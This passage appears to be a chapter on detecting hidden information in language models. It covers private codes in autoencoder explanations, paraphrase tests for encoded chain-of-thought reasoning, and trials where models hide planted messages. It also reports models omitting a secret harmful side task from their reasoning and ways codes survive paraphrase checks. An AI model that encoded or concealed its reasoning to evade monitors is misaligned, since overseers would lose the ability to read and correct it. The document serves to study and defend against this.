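The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even to be in English. Anthropic's explanations can be almost 500 tokens long, which leaves plenty of room for a code. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a text of that length could carry up to about 8,300 bits. Only the warm start and the penalty in step 4 keep the text close to ordinary English.

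### Rewriting the explanations

In early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE rose. The text had become a code that the reconstructor could use but people could not, like the one CycleGAN learned in training. A rising FVE is therefore no evidence that an explanation is readable.

With the warm start, the explanations stayed readable, but readable text can still carry a code in its choice of words, as the complaint summary did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor had relied on exact words or their order, the FVE should have dropped sharply. It dropped only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The researchers concluded there was little evidence of steganography,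 although they think enough further training would probably produce it.

Two other rewrites reduced the FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The researchers expected both drops because these rewrites remove content. That is a reasonable explanation for the summaries, but the second drop needs more explanation because contradictory claims can't all be true. Either the rewriting model removed true claims along with the false ones, or some false claims were helping the reconstructor.

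An editing experiment gives better evidence that the reconstructor responds to the ordinary meaning of words. The researchers edited the explanation of the couplet so that it described a mouse and cheese instead of a rabbit and carrots. They rebuilt an activation from each version, scaled the difference between the two, and added it to the model's real activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. If the reconstructor used "rabbit" as an arbitrary codeword, we would not expect changing it to "mouse" to have this effect.

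However, the paraphrase test can miss information hidden in false claims, because a faithful paraphrase keeps every claim, true or false. If the verbalizer always mentions a mirror when the text is about a compass, and the reconstructor has learned this, the French translation will mention a mirror too and the FVE will hardly change.

### Starting from false explanations

The warm start uses Claude's guesses about what a model might be representing, so the final explanations could depend on the quality of those guesses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers instead asked Claude for statements that were related to each text but false. They then trained the autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, alongside a control that started from ordinary guesses.

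After the warm start, the FVE was 0.33 for the false version and 0.61 for the control. By the end of training, the false version had almost caught up, at 0.68 compared with 0.70. But when a Claude model checked the false version's explanations against the original texts, it judged 99.3% of the claims implausible, meaning untrue of the text. Training had hardly made these explanations more truthful. The control did better, but the Claude model still judged 92.4% of the control's claims implausible, up from 79% after the warm start.

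The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true details account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word has a large influence on the activation. In a side experiment, they trained an autoencoder on only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, which is about the last word, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

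The other explanation is that the false claims are informative. Claude may invent different falsehoods for different kinds of text, and the reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which activations. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from its teacher's number sequences.

The side experiment favours the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second. A more direct test would give the false explanations to a reconstructor trained only on true ones. That reconstructor should do nearly as well if reconstruction depends mostly on the last word, and much worse if the falsehoods work as a code.

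Training does remove text that carries no information. In another run, the researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. A sentence that is always the same carries zero bits about the activation and uses up tokens that could carry some. Training does not push the verbalizer to drop a false claim in the same way if the claim varies with the text and the reconstructor has learned what it goes with.

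### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims instead of whole explanations. The audit uses a score, r, based on the cosine between the rebuilt and the true activation, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

r = (cos(AR(z), h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and unrelated activations, so chance gives 0 and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. For each claim c, the auditor changes that claim to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the explanation alone, and measures the fall:

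Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

If the fall exceeds a threshold, the reconstruction depends on the claim. Dingeto calls such a claim grounded, though it may be false.

The edits have to change only the intended claim. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor did this 68.4% of the time. Most of its other edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The editor that Dingeto used for the published results got 99.3% of its edits right.

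To know which claims were true, Dingeto trained small language models on artificial stories. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The autoencoder explains an activation taken after the first three slots and before the last two, so the activation cannot contain the activity or the ending. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The explanation scored 0.94 while getting four of the five details wrong:

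| Slot | Explanation | Truth | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | market | forest | 0.10 |
| Object | mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| Activity | paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| Ending | shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. The clearest case is the word "paint", which can't describe anything in the activation because the model had not yet reached the activity. But flipping it hurt the reconstruction more than any other flip, so the verbalizer must have been using its choice of activity to transmit something else. A choice among eight activities can carry up to 3 bits.

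Dingeto calls false wording of this kind a private code when only the verbalizer's own partner can use it. Private codes appeared in all five runs that used standard training, three on these stories and two on marketplace stories. On the affected slots, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

These codes arise through training, without anyone designing them or rewarding concealment. Suppose the verbalizer happens to write "mirror" slightly more often for one group of activations. The reconstructor learns to move its estimate towards that group whenever it reads "mirror". Explanations of that group that say "mirror" then earn a higher reward, whether or not the story contains a mirror, so the verbalizer writes the word more often for that group.

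### Swapping the reconstructor

To test whether the wording was private to the audited pair, Dingeto repeated the flips with an independent reconstructor that had not trained on the pair's explanations. On the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The overall score fell by between 0.17 and 0.38.

The independent reconstructor lowered the score but kept its sensitivity to true claims. A worse reconstructor would also lower the score, even if there were no code, but it should lose that sensitivity too. Dingeto also trained independent reconstructors on differently worded sentences that put the slots in another order and shared only the slot words with the original template. The results were within about 0.05 of the first swap. The code therefore depended on how the original pair used the slot words, not on a quirk of the template.

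The paraphrase check needs to be paired with a test that swaps the reconstructor. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the same reconstructor, so it can expose a code in synonyms or word order. Giving the original text to a different reconstructor can expose a code in the claims themselves, which paraphrasing preserves.

An estimate of mutual information would also miss a code in the claims. If the word "mirror" reliably appears with one group of activations, it carries information about them even if they have nothing to do with mirrors. That information counts as visible content, because "mirror" is part of the text's plain meaning, but a person who reads the text is still misled. To detect this, an auditor has to measure how much a reader who takes the words literally gets right, as in the comparison between readers who know a code and readers who don't.

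Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study differently. Small added components learn to predict chosen facts from the model's activations as it trains, which pushes the model to keep those facts easy to read. New autoencoders trained on such models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs.

The remedy worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on real text. Without it, the reconstruction depended on 48% of the verbalizer's words, but only 6% of the verbalizer's words occurred in the text. With it, 44% occurred in the text. The gap between the share of words the reconstruction depended on and the share that occurred in the text narrowed only from 42 to 33 percentage points, so false words still helped the reconstruction.

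### A released autoencoder that relies on gist

The sandbox models are tiny, and their stories leave only a few slots for a code. Dingeto therefore also audited the autoencoder that Anthropic's team released for Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,517 specific claims from explanations of ordinary web text. The explanations scored 0.84, but the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the claims. That share fell from 4.2% to 1.6% as the threshold rose from 0.02 to 0.10.

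The true share is probably higher, because the flip test isn't very sensitive. In one control, Dingeto used a topic that the activation was known to encode, and the reconstruction score detected it only 28% of the time. Redundancy in the explanations may be part of the reason. The explanation of the couplet, for instance, mentions rabbits repeatedly, so changing one mention would leave the reconstructor with the others.

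Dingeto then altered the explanations in the same spirit as Anthropic's check. The table shows how the score changed.

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

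Of the changes tested, the paraphrase and the synonyms would have done the most damage to a code in the exact wording. The paraphrase lowered the score by 11% and the synonyms by 17%, which are rough upper limits on such a code's contribution. The real contribution may be smaller, since paraphrases lose some meaning and the reconstructor had trained on the verbalizer's own style. Masking the content words removed nearly all of the score. Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the text's gist, meaning its general topic and sense.

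The sandbox and the released Qwen autoencoder therefore pass the reconstruction test for different reasons. In the sandbox, specific false words carried information that only the partner could use. In the Qwen autoencoder, almost no specific claim, true or false, made a measurable difference, so a code that depends on single words is unlikely. The flips could still miss a code spread thinly over many words.

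Dingeto attributes the missing details mainly to the activation itself. A linear probe, which tries to read a property from the activation with a weighted sum, recovered specific facts only about a third as well as gist. It is safer to conclude that the facts are hard to read than that they are absent, because an activation can identify a whole prompt even when simple probes recover little of it, as the injectivity theorem illustrates.

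A high score also gives little protection against someone who edits an explanation to make it false. On Pythia-160M, replacing a true word with a randomly chosen false one lowered the score by 0.173. When Dingeto instead searched for the false word that lowered the score least, the drop was only 0.022.

### Restating the input

Another objection is that the explanations may give an auditor nothing beyond the text the model has just read. A verbalizer could recover the preceding words from the activation and write them down, and the reconstructor could run them through its layers to get the activation back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion and found partial evidence of it, as explanations sometimes quote the context word for word. Complete copying was impossible in their set-up because the contexts were longer than the explanations.

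When Dingeto gave the Qwen reconstructor the original text instead of the explanation, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27. A paraphrase of the text scored 0.24. So the explanation gives the reconstructor much more usable information than the text does. Some of the difference arises because the reconstructor was trained only on explanations, although Dingeto judges this to be the smaller part.

A stronger control keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each of four base models had three versions, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The researchers gave all three versions identical prompts that contained none of these words, and applied the base model's verbalizer without further training.

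The explanation named the secret word of the model that produced the activation at 12% to 25% of positions in the shared text, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The prompt was the same for all three versions, so it carried none of the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits needed to tell them apart, and the verbalizer must have got the word from the activation.

This only partly answers the objection. It shows that explanations can contain information that isn't in the text, but not how much of a typical explanation is information of that kind. These models had also been trained specifically to keep one word active, which may make that word unusually easy to find.

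In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the text.

The explanations can't have contained more information about the author than the text did, apart from what the model already knew. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The round trip made information usable for the smaller model, much as decryption does. An explanation that mostly reflects its input can therefore still be useful, though less so to an auditor who has a stronger model to read the original.

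### Telling a true account from a false one

Two critiques from October 2026 concern the reconstruction score itself. Denamganaï proves that it is blind to what words mean. Take any autoencoder and swap words in everything the verbalizer writes, so that "compass" becomes "mirror" and "mirror" becomes "compass". Then have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads. If σ is the swap, the new round trip is

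(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where AV is the verbalizer and ∘ means that the step on the right happens first. The two swaps cancel, so every reconstruction score stays exactly the same, while a person who reads the explanation now gets the wrong object. The argument works for any one-to-one relabelling of texts. No FVE, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will understand the explanations correctly.

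The proof doesn't imply that real autoencoders use such relabellings, and a warm start on English makes an extreme one unlikely. Denamganaï therefore also measured what readers could learn from the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote short true accounts of the exchange, then up to eight rivals for each that changed one or two claims. A judge, itself a language model, read the explanation and chose the account that fitted best. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting half. To see how much the judge could guess, Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from other conversations and calculated

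gain = (score − guessing score) / (1 − guessing score)

With Qwen's explanations, the judge scored 0.615, compared with 0.563 for guessing, a gain of 12%. With Gemma's, the gain was about 26%. A judge that read the conversation itself gained 99.7%, partly because a similar judge had already filtered out rival accounts that seemed as accurate as the true one. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the judge with Qwen's explanations scored 0.857. The explanations were good enough to identify a conversation but rarely good enough to settle its details, which fits Dingeto's finding that the reconstruction relies on gist.

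Denamganaï also swapped the reconstructors, as Dingeto had done in the sandbox, but measured how well each separated true accounts from false ones. With Qwen's explanations, Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own, with gains of 18.1% and 17.8%, so the Qwen pair showed no sign of a private code that helped with this task. With Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's. That suggests some private convention, but the result reversed when Denamganaï reworded the true accounts, and the reason is unknown. Private codes can't be the main reason the Gemma autoencoder separated true from false accounts poorly, because it did so even with its own reconstructor.

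Conversations are an easy case because an auditor can read them. Denamganaï's harder test was whether the explanations would reveal that a hint in the prompt had caused Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-12B to choose a particular answer. An auditor can establish this only by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe found the information in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them learned little about its effect. The information failed to reach the output, which is the opposite problem from a hidden message.

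Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text must identify an activation for the activation to be rebuilt from it, but need not correctly describe what the activation does. For example, an explanation might include the claims that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score.

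Šekrst and Geld apply this to a test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, not to whether it is true, and that true claims are the closest on average. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had themselves called the results noisy and the reconstructor a weak check on individual claims. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the test provides no evidence about claims such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news".

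Šekrst and Geld prefer to check a claim of that kind by changing the activation and watching what the model does. The couplet experiment did this, and the rhyme changed as predicted about half the time. They accept that the experiment connects the state to the rhyme, but the evidence comes from the model's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score.

Further training on the same loss may not make the explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout. Every test score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the explanations became less useful for dating books and for identifying the method behind a maths answer. This may be because details more useful to the reconstructor replaced details useful to an auditor.

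Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for the last fifty steps of training made the explanations substantially more accurate. With the same reward from the start of training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges.

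## Rewording a model's reasoning to see whether performance falls

When a language model writes a chain of thought before answering a maths problem, some of the working may be in its choice of words or layout instead of in what the text means. Researchers call this encoded reasoning. An auditor can test for it by rewording the chain of thought without changing its meaning, then counting how many problems the model still gets right. The rewording would remove any encoded working, so a model that relied on it should solve fewer problems. If the model solves just as many, it probably didn't need encoded reasoning.

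Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used similar rewrites on explanations of hidden states, but measured reconstruction. The test in this section measures whether the model gets the right answer, so it can only find a code that helps with the task.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, published a test of this kind on the company's alignment blog in 2025. The test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model for correct answers and may leave it free to write whatever helps it reach them. Ordinary English is a wordy way to do mathematics, so a more compact private code could in principle help.

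The test has four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning that led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a correct answer.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase each one.
3. Take the base model that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from. Train one copy to imitate the original reasoning and another to imitate the paraphrases, both with the final answers.
4. Have each copy write its own reasoning and answers for 1,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and compare their accuracy.

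If the original wording contained intermediate steps that the model needed, the second copy should do worse, because it has only seen reasoning without those steps. The two copies were almost equally accurate. Roger's later comments imply a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, and each score had a standard error of about 1 point.

Equal accuracy would mean little if the model could solve the problems without reasoning. Roger therefore trained one copy to answer with no reasoning and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Counting gives the model as much room for computation as a long chain of thought, but contains no reasoning about the problem. Both copies did badly, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

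Roger also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the reasoning in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent, and accuracy was slightly lower. The comparison isn't exact, because in the main experiment he had dropped the roughly 10% of texts whose length changed by more than a quarter, and he didn't do that for the chunks. Four weaker base models were much less accurate overall, but again, learning from paraphrases instead of originals made little difference.

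In another variant, Roger deleted words at random before training one of the weaker models. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% lowered it a lot. If the originals had contained a fragile code, the deletions should have lowered accuracy more for them than for the paraphrases, which would already have lost the code. Roger found no significant difference, but he considers the result ambiguous because the base model had trouble imitating damaged text of either kind.

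#### How much reasoning could still be encoded?

A small gap could also mean that the paraphraser had removed only part of a code. Roger read the paraphrases and judged that they must have broken at least 20% of any link between the wording and the answers. If E is the accuracy that the model owes to encoded reasoning and f is the share of it that paraphrasing removes, then

gap = f × E, so E = gap / f

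With a gap of 1.4 points and f of at least 0.2, E is at most 7 points. Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so on this estimate a code could account for no more than about a seventh of the benefit. Roger said that a gap of about 5 points on a future model would worry him a great deal. By the same calculation, a gap that size would mean a code could add up to 25 points to accuracy.

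This bound is rough because the 20% is one person's judgement and the formula assumes that removing a fifth of a code removes a fifth of its benefit. A code without error correction might stop working altogether after losing much less than a fifth, while a redundant code might lose that much and still work almost as well.

The formula also multiplies sampling error by five. If the two scores were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a true gap of 4 points would be hard to exclude, and E could be as high as 20. The actual margin of error is smaller because both copies answered the same questions. Roger adds that a small amount of visible reasoning might produce most of the 50-point benefit, in which case accuracy would be a poor measure of how much of the reasoning is hidden.

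### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

A more direct test would be to pause the unmodified model after each paragraph, replace the paragraph with a paraphrase, and let the model continue from there. This would prevent a code in the wording of one paragraph from reaching the next.

Interrupting the model's reasoning itself lowers accuracy. In an exploratory test, Roger asked the model to break up its thoughts into marked blocks, without paraphrasing anything. Accuracy on MATH fell by about 7 points, five times the gap in the training experiment. An auditor who paraphrased the reasoning without first running this check might have reported the 7 points as evidence of a code.

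Subtracting the performance drop caused by the blocks isn't enough, because the model also has to continue from text in an unfamiliar style. Its next paragraph will partly imitate that style, the paraphraser then rewrites that paragraph, and small losses of meaning can build up over a long chain of thought.

Roger sketched a version that should interfere less. The auditor cuts the reasoning into blocks, paraphrases a random number of them starting from the first, and trains the model on the result before the live test, so that it gets used to continuing from paraphrased reasoning. But this training might also teach the model a form of the code that survives paraphrasing, which would make a good score weaker evidence against hidden information.

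A large fall in accuracy can also overstate how much information a code carried. In the loan experiments described earlier, the codes that Anwar and colleagues planted added about 30 points to accuracy. Yet after one rewrite, the trained reader's accuracy fell from 100% to 38%. The reader had learned to rely on the code, so when the rewrite scrambled it, the reader did worse than if it had used only the finances. Roger avoided this problem by training a fresh model on the paraphrases, so that it never came to depend on the original wording.

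### What a gap or its absence could mean

Anwar and colleagues argue that the training test is hard to interpret whatever the result. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no code. But the paraphraser may also have left a code intact, so that both copies trained on it, or the base model may have failed to learn the code from the examples, so neither copy could use it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have dropped real reasoning steps, or the paraphrases may just be harder to imitate.

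Roger had acknowledged several of these problems himself. When readers questioned the test in 2025, they mainly discussed whether paraphrasing breaks a code. Suppose a paraphraser always turns "begin" into "commence" and "start" into "set off". Both words change, but the choice between them still carries one bit, and a model could learn the new pair as easily as the old one. Roger replied that his paraphraser had instructions to standardise the text and chose its words partly at random. Replacing both words with the same one removes the bit, and so does choosing the replacement at random. He accepted that nobody knew how close the real paraphraser came to this, so he assumed only 20% in his bound.

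Some codes survive paraphrase, and Anwar and colleagues confirmed that the codes they had planted in loan summaries did. Roger agrees that his test can't detect such codes, and guesses that current models use them as little as they use the codes it can detect.

Readers also objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paraphraser, might share a code with its successor and preserve it. Roger agreed that the choice of paraphraser wasn't ideal but said he would be very surprised if the older model could recognise the newer one's code. Subliminal learning between related models is a reason to check, and a simple way would be to repeat the test with a paraphraser from another company.

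He had told the paraphraser to use common formatting so that the style would be familiar to the base model, which addresses the concern that paraphrases are harder to imitate. He has a weaker answer to the possibility that the base model never learned the code. An auditor could compare the accuracy of the copy trained on originals with that of the model that wrote them. If the copy is much less accurate, it may have missed something that the original model used, although 10,000 examples might also be too few to teach it ordinary mathematics at that level.

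#### Damage to the meaning

Roger's examples show how a paraphrase can alter the reasoning. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then decides to double-check. The paraphrase gives the same answer but follows it with "This is wrong." The model trained on the paraphrases learned to use that phrase repeatedly. The small gap is somewhat more reassuring as a result, because accuracy hardly fell even though the paraphrases had lost some meaning as well as wording.

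Anwar and colleagues measured this kind of damage directly. They gave a paraphraser either mild instructions, adapted from Roger's, to keep every detail, or aggressive instructions to disrupt any possible hidden channel while keeping the meaning. A language model then compared 600 original summaries with their paraphrases and judged that paraphrasing had damaged 3% under the mild instructions and 16% under the aggressive ones.

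The errors were obvious. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly ones, and another changed 12 years in a job to "a decade and a half". The same model wrote and judged the paraphrases and may have missed some of its own mistakes, so the true error rates could be higher.

A second measurement doesn't depend on the judge. The researchers took 2,000 summaries that contained no code and had a reader decide each loan from the original summary and from a paraphrase of it.

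| Code-free summaries | All decisions correct | Approvals correct | Refusals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Mild paraphrase | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressive paraphrase | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by only 3 points under the aggressive paraphrase because two opposite changes partly canceled out. The vaguer wording left out negative details such as high expenses, so the reader approved more applicants. Its accuracy rose for applicants who should get a loan and fell for those who should not. In a sample of only applicants who should be refused, accuracy would have fallen by 8 points even though the text contained no hidden code.

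The two sets of instructions also show why choosing a better paraphraser is a hard way to fix the test. The aggressive instructions disrupted more of the planted codes but also damaged the facts more. Anwar and colleagues prefer to measure the steganographic gap, which requires no rewriting. But they note that codes that emerge in training may be easier to disrupt than planted ones, and that mathematical reasoning may leave less room for a code than loan summaries do. Their experiments show that the paraphrase test can fail, but they don't measure how often it does.

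### Checks that developers have published

Anthropic has repeated Roger's test on newer models and published the results in its system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany a release. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used 11,000 mathematical transcripts from reinforcement learning and a newer paraphraser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that made it copy fewer long passages from the original. They tested the two trained copies on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

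The copies performed very similarly. Anthropic concluded that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses when it reasons about maths is probably understandable to people. The competition has only 30 problems across its two papers, so this version of the test measures small gaps in performance less precisely than Roger's, which used 1,500 problems.

In April 2026, Anthropic ran the test on Claude Mythos Preview with 9,000 transcripts and an internal maths benchmark, and reached the same conclusion. In both cases, the transcripts came from a version of the model that had not finished training, because the test takes a lot of resources. Anthropic expects a code would emerge gradually, and that version had already been through most of its reinforcement learning.

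Rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning could teach it to hide things. Anthropic tried to avoid this with Opus 4.6, but a technical error let the content of the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. Opus 4.6 also learned from the reasoning of earlier Claude models, so it could in principle have picked up a habit from them without any new reward for it.

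A model can also keep information from a monitor by leaving it out of its reasoning. In one test, Anthropic told models to secretly carry out a harmful side task alongside their main job. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. A paraphrase test can't detect this kind of omission because the text contains no hidden information for rewording to remove. Anthropic likewise warns that although Mythos Preview probably doesn't use encoded reasoning, it may not always write down what a monitor would need to know.

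Later models give more reason to run such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, reports that the reasoning had become somewhat denser and harder to interpret, with more jargon. How much a reader can understand depends more on the reader when there is more jargon, even though jargon isn't a code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, ranks the model among the best the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

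The latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Testers found that they communicate more clearly than their predecessors, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Clearer writing helps human readers, but it could still contain a hidden code.

OpenAI had published no check for encoded reasoning by April 2026, when Anwar and colleagues described Anthropic as the only frontier developer to have reported one. They reproduce a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 whose word choices are so strange that they can't tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at a code. Outsiders can't use Roger's method to find out, because it requires the base model and a large supply of unedited reasoning, which usually only the developer has.

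### Adding a control text

Paraphrasing can lower performance by damaging a text's meaning or by removing a hidden code. An auditor can separate these effects by also paraphrasing a second set of texts that should contain no code. Suppose the complaint assistant now writes a chain of thought about each complaint before deciding whether to uphold it, and that half of the complaints deserve to be upheld. After a new round of training, the company suspects that the assistant has begun to encode part of its reasoning in its choice of words.

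The auditor collects the assistant's reasoning about 1,000 complaints. As a control, the auditor also collects reasoning about the same complaints from the version of the assistant that existed before the new training. The same paraphraser rewrites both sets. The current assistant then decides each case from the reasoning alone, with these invented results:

| Reasoning | Original | Paraphrased | Fall |
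|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Control | 80% | 75% | 5 points |

Without the second row, the whole 12-point fall might look like the effect of a code. But paraphrasing also cost 5 points on text that should have no code to lose, so that much is probably due to lost meaning and unfamiliar style. The estimate for the code is the difference:

(90 − 78) − (80 − 75) = 7 points

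If we treat the four scores as independent, the 95% margin of error with 1,000 complaints in each cell is about 5 points. So the code accounts for about 2 to 12 points of the fall.

Subtracting one fall from the other assumes that paraphrasing lowers accuracy on both sets by the same number of points. It might instead remove the same share of the accuracy that reasoning adds above the 50% expected from guessing. The control reasoning added 30 points before paraphrasing and 25 after, so it kept five-sixths of its benefit. If the suspect reasoning had also kept five-sixths of its 40 points, accuracy would have fallen to 83.3%. It fell to 78%, which leaves 5.3 points to attribute to the code instead of 7. An auditor should report both figures, since the data don't show which assumption is right.

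The control has to resemble the suspect text closely. In the loan experiments, the aggressive paraphraser damaged between 12% and 24% of summaries, depending on how they were written. If the new training made the assistant's reasoning longer or more technical, the paraphraser might drop more of its content, and the extra loss in performance would look like evidence of a code. Comparing results separately for upheld and rejected complaints would show whether paraphrasing affected one group more than the other, as it did in the loan decisions.

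If the earlier version of the assistant already used the code, the subtraction would remove part of the effect the auditor is looking for. Reasoning written by people avoids this problem, but its style is less similar to the assistant's. Using both controls would show how much the estimate depends on the choice of control.

The same idea works with Roger's method, but it takes four training runs instead of two, because the suspect text and the control text each need one run on the original and one on the paraphrase. Since each copy of the model learns the style it will use, the paraphrases aren't penalised for being unfamiliar. Neither design can find a code that the paraphraser leaves intact, because such a code would not add to the fall in performance.

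## Trials with hidden messages of known content

When an auditor tests an ordinary model, nobody knows which outputs contain hidden information, so the auditor can't count how much the test missed. Researchers therefore plant the information themselves. They tell a model to hide a particular phrase in an answer, or give it a particular trait, and check what each test finds.

Suppose the company tells a copy of its assistant to hide a message in each of 200 complaint summaries and to write another 200 normally. A detector flags 150 of the first group and 10 of the second, so it catches 75% of the hidden messages and has a false-positive rate of 5%. If the company didn't know which summaries contained messages, it would know only that the detector had flagged 160 of the 400.

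The two rates also help the company interpret alarms in ordinary use. If one summary in 1,000 contained a message, the detector would correctly flag about 75 of every 100,000 summaries and wrongly flag about 5,000. As with canaries in training data, though, the rates apply only to messages like the planted ones.

### Four roles

Many studies have one model hide a message, have another try to recover it, and count the successes. A failure could then mean that the first model never hid the message or that the second couldn't find it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, therefore examine each role separately:

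- The encoder gets an ordinary task, such as giving travel advice, along with a private message and a rule for encoding it. It writes an answer that should do the task and hide the message.
- The decoder gets the task, the answer and the rule, and tries to recover the message.
- The detector gets only the task and the answer, and rates how suspicious the answer looks.
- The verifier is a fixed program that knows the message. It tries a list of extraction procedures on the answer and checks whether any of them produces the message.

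The researchers also checked whether the message appeared openly in the answer. This check matters most for weak models. In a separate set of tests, Llama-3.1-8B recovered 9.3% of its own messages, but in nearly three-quarters of those cases it had written the message openly.

In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 400 answers under each of six rules, 7,200 in total. The messages were phrases of one to four words, and each model tried to decode its own answers. The models recovered 4,821 messages. The verifier could extract 3,861 of these, another 14 appeared openly, and 946 remain unexplained. The verifier also extracted 168 messages that the models had missed. Counting only recoveries would have classed those 168 as failures, although the messages were in the text.

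### Messages in unexpected places

At first, the verifier's list covered only the most direct way of following each rule. Under one rule, it found no messages in Gemini's 400 answers, yet Gemini had recovered 331 messages from them. The researchers examined the answers and found messages in patterns of wording that the instructions had not specified. They added six procedures for such patterns, and the verifier found messages in another 706 answers, 675 of them Gemini's. The share of Gemini's answers with a verified message rose from 42.8%, the lowest of the three models, to 71.0%, the highest.

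Searching for patterns after seeing the data can turn up coincidences, especially when the procedures try many starting points in each text. As a control, Tailor and colleagues ran the new procedures on 1,500 answers, searching each for a message that belonged to a different answer, and found no matches. The true rate of chance matches is therefore probably below 0.2%, or at most about 14 of the 7,200 answers. Coincidence can't explain the 706, though the models may not have chosen these patterns deliberately.

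Recovery depended heavily on which model did the decoding. From 158 answers that used one of the unexpected patterns, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. All three could decode nearly every message when the encoded string appeared openly in the text, so GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 probably had trouble with the pattern.

To check this, the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 how and where to extract the hidden symbols from 72 of Gemini's answers. From the symbols they extracted, GPT-5.4 mini rebuilt 29 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 rebuilt 25. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols, the totals rose to 72 and 56. The answers carried the same information about the messages in both cases, but the two models couldn't use much of it when they had to extract the symbols themselves.

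### Changing one letter

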